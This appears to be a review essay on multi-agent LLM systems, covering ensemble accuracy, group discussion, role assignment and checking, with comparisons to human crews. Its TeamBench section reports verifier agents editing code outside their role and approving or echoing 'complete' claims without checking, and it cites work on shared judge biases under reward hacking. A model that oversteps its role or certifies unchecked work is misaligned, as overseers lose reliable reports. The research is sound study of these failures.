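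A team that mixed five models of similar accuracy had an error 6.6 per cent lower than the average for teams of copies of a single one of those models, but it did no better than a team of copies of the best one. Fortuna and Bertalanič calculated results for 4,928 mixtures, and none was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. A mixture's error depended almost entirely on how accurate its members were and hardly at all on how much their errors differed.

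These were fairly small models with extended reasoning switched off, so the exact figures may not apply to leading models. But leading models can have the same practical problem. If one model is clearly better, adding others for variety can lower the team's average quality by more than the variety helps. A mixed team is most attractive when its members are about equally good, or when nobody knows which is best.

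### Group discussion and shared notes

Discussion between copies produces agreement more easily than accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič let the copies in each team see each other's answers and revise their own over two more rounds. In teams of five, disagreement fell by 93 per cent, and for 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies settled on the same number on at least half the questions. Averaging and discussion together reduced the error by about 2 per cent compared with one copy's. When copies revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, they improved at least as much, but their answers spread further apart.

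*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports a case in which discussion did harm.

In this 2026 paper, agents forecast the outcomes of prediction markets, and in one market their criticism of each other suppressed a correct minority view. A human crew can lose a good objection in the same way, but copies have no captain to fear, so rank can't be the only reason this happens.

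Shared notes carry a similar risk. Beaumaster and Schrater compared teams whose observers each read the transcript with teams in which everyone used a single copy's reading. With five lives, the teams with separate readings lost 15 to 19 per cent of the achievable gain relative to teams with independent errors of the same frequency, and the teams with a shared reading lost 20 to 36 per cent. Recording only one call's interpretation in a log therefore reduces three chances of being right to one, while recording the original evidence preserves some of the extra chances. This evidence about notes is indirect, because the observers shared a conclusion about one game, not a record kept across tasks.

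The results for human forecasters were similar. Those who had received the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than those with different training. Pairs from the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were both wrong 15 per cent more often than pairs from different teams, and groups of three were all wrong 21 per cent more often. People may not have joined teams at random, so being on the same team may not be the cause. If it is, that is good news for crews, whose members need common training but can still take their readings separately.

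### What failure counts leave open

Adding memory will help a team of models only if forgetting causes its failures. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures in 1,642 records of work by seven multi-agent systems. Loss of conversation history made up 2.8 per cent of the failures. Missing or incomplete checks made up 8.2 per cent and incorrect checks 9.1 per cent. Faults in a system's design were the largest group, at 44.2 per cent, followed by agents working at cross purposes, at 32.3 per cent.

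These shares depend on which systems are studied and how failures are categorized. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) judged that 39 of 50 randomly sampled failures reported on the code-sharing site GitHub did not fit any of Cemri and colleagues' 14 types. Designers also can't use a count of failures to predict what adding a feature would do. For example, forgetting may be a rare cause of failure because most of these systems already passed their history along.

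Cemri and colleagues made one direct change to the roles in a system. They gave one role the final say, and success rose by 9.4 per cent with the same underlying model. A team of models may get this benefit without the reluctance to speak up that rank can cause in a cockpit.

Researchers can test what a role contributes by removing the agent that fills it, but this can remove the wrong role. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that many programs assign roles from a list in the order they create the agents. Suppose the list is planner, programmer, tester. If a researcher removes the second agent, the third becomes the programmer and the team loses its tester instead. A fair test has to keep every remaining agent's instructions the same.

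### Job titles and real jobs

A navy bearing taker and a plotter see an error differently because they look at different things in their jobs. Telling one model copy that it is a planner and another that it is a critic doesn't give them different things to look at.

Giving a model an expert's title can even make it less accurate. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that instructions to act as an expert lowered accuracy on a broad test of knowledge from 71.6 to 68.0 per cent. Such a title adds no expertise that the model lacked, but it may change the style of an answer, and the paper found benefits of that kind elsewhere.

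Telling models to use different methods is more promising than giving them titles. When Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each of five models a different way to break down an estimate, the team's error fell by 4.6 per cent, but the drop was no longer significant after they corrected for testing six such changes. In Hanabi, Beaumaster and Schrater swapped the labels of the two conventions for half of each team's copies. This stopped the copies from all picking the first option on the list when they had no evidence, but the teams still did worse than teams with independent errors in all 12 settings, significantly so in three. MAKER's designers had suggested rewording questions to make errors more independent. On this evidence, rewording can remove a superficial habit but not most of the shared misreading.

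*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of roles, and uses mostly programming tasks. A planner reads the full requirements and writes instructions. An executor writes and runs the code but sees only a short brief and what the planner passes on. A verifier reads the requirements and checks the executor's work, then passes or fails that work. In one version, the prompts merely describe these roles. In the other, the operating system enforces them, so the executor cannot open the full requirements and the verifier cannot change the code.

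In 400 valid runs with models from three families, enforcing the roles made no significant difference to how many tasks the teams completed, but it did change who did the work. Verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times when the restriction was only in the prompt, and 72 times when it was enforced. A team whose roles are set only by prompts may therefore be one model doing the whole job several times and making the same mistakes each time.

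When the members of a team really do have access to different information, they have to pass it on, and some of it can be lost. The planners' messages contained 79 per cent of the critical terms in the requirements, but on average only 21 per cent of the terms a planner passed on appeared in the executor's commands and their results. An executor could follow an instruction without repeating its words, so the true loss is smaller. Adding a planner raised the average score by 2.4 points out of 100. The scores of full teams and of a single agent with access to everything differed by only half a point.

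That average includes a 15.7-point gain for the team on the fifth of tasks where the single agent scored lowest, and losses of 7 to 10 points on the three-fifths where it scored highest. Kim, Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help when a single agent does poorly. Some of this difference would appear even if teams had no effect, because the single agent's lowest scores are partly due to bad luck, and a second attempt of any kind would tend to score higher.

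Roles make a bigger difference when each involves separate work. *PublicAgent* (2025) describes a system that answers questions from public data, and reports the effect of removing its agents one at a time. Without the agent that finds the data or the one that analyses it, the system often produced nothing useful. Without the agent that interprets the question or the one that writes the report, it still produced answers, but worse ones. This shows that the jobs are necessary, but not that separate agents have to do them or that one agent notices another's mistakes.

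Different models can also suit different jobs. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), putting two models in the roles that suited them raised accuracy by up to 44 per cent, and swapping them could lower it by 36 per cent. Crews also make use of differences in ability, but a navy develops its sailors' abilities through training and promotion, while a designer has to test models to find out what each does well.

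### A checker that passes half of the failures

Designers add a separate checker more readily than any other crew feature, but TeamBench's verifiers did the job badly. Across teams that mixed models from three companies, verifiers approved 49 per cent of the work that failed an automatic test and rejected less than 19 per cent of the work that passed. Many verifiers returned no verdict, which is also of little use. Counting a missing verdict as a refusal to approve lowers the approval rate for failed work to 22 per cent.

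Some verifiers approved work without looking at the executor's evidence. Others repeated the executor's claim that the job was complete without checking it against the requirements. The second fault resembles a pilot saying "set and cross-checked" without looking at the dial, although fatigue or hurry can't explain it in a model.

Kim, Kim and colleagues also ran 155 tasks with and without the verifier, using Gemini 3 Flash in every role. Removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. But Gemini 3 Flash was a poor verifier in the mixed teams, where it approved 77 per cent of failing work, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini. The result suggests that a bad verifier can be worse than none, but it isn't evidence that checking is useless.

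Even a poor checker can be useful if the designer uses its verdicts only to discard work. Suppose that 40 of every 100 pieces of work are good, and that the checker approves 81 per cent of the good ones and 49 per cent of the bad. It will approve about 32 good pieces and 29 bad ones, so about 52 per cent of the approved work will be good, up from 40 per cent before checking. Also requiring a second checker's approval would raise this to about 65 per cent if its errors were independent of the first's, but would leave it at 52 per cent if it made exactly the same errors.

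All-human teams did the same tasks under the same restrictions, but in only 11 sessions. Participants rated the verifier's role highly, and only 4 of 32 questionnaires listed missed verification as a main cause of trouble, while 14 listed information that had not reached the right person. This is weak evidence that people checked well, because they can't report faults they never noticed. When one person worked with two agents, the typical session lasted three minutes instead of 26, and 16 of the 17 people approved the result. Adding a human checker to a tree may therefore help little if that person mostly just approves results.

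### What only an outside test can catch

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that agreement among checkers can't rule out an error they all share. Suppose three judges each give longer answers one mark more than they deserve. Their scores will be identical to those of three perfect judges in a world where longer answers really are one mark better. No analysis of the scores can distinguish these cases, however many judges there are. Distinguishing them requires outside information, and another model is a doubtful source if it also favours long answers.

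TeamBench's automatic tests are such a source, and without them nobody would have known that the verifiers were passing so much bad work. The verifiers could read the code but not run it. We can't tell from the experiment how many more faults they would have caught if they had been able to run tests themselves.

Outside information also has to address the specific error the copies make. Fortuna and Bertalanič used questions with known answers to calculate a correction for each model, then applied it to other questions. For the median model, a 30-copy team's error was 1.5 per cent lower than a single copy's without the correction and 4.3 per cent lower with it. The correction removed the model's general tendency to guess too high, but it couldn't fix errors specific to individual questions.

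Giving the models a calculator made their estimates much worse. When they had to list factors for a program to multiply, the share of answers wrong by more than a hundredfold rose from 52 to 67 per cent. The program multiplied correctly, but the models had chosen bad factors, just as the navy novice correctly measured a distance that was no use for getting home on time.

Waiting for evidence was one successful remedy in the Hanabi experiments. Beaumaster and Schrater tested a statistical program that infers each player's convention from the player's responses to hints and shares its conclusion with the whole team. After one round of observation, teams that acted on all the program's conclusions did worse than teams that gave only hints safe under either convention. Teams that kept to safe hints until the program had some evidence about a player gained at least 30 per cent of the benefit of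 perfect knowledge. Waiting did not make the program's conclusions more independent, but it kept the team from acting on guesses.
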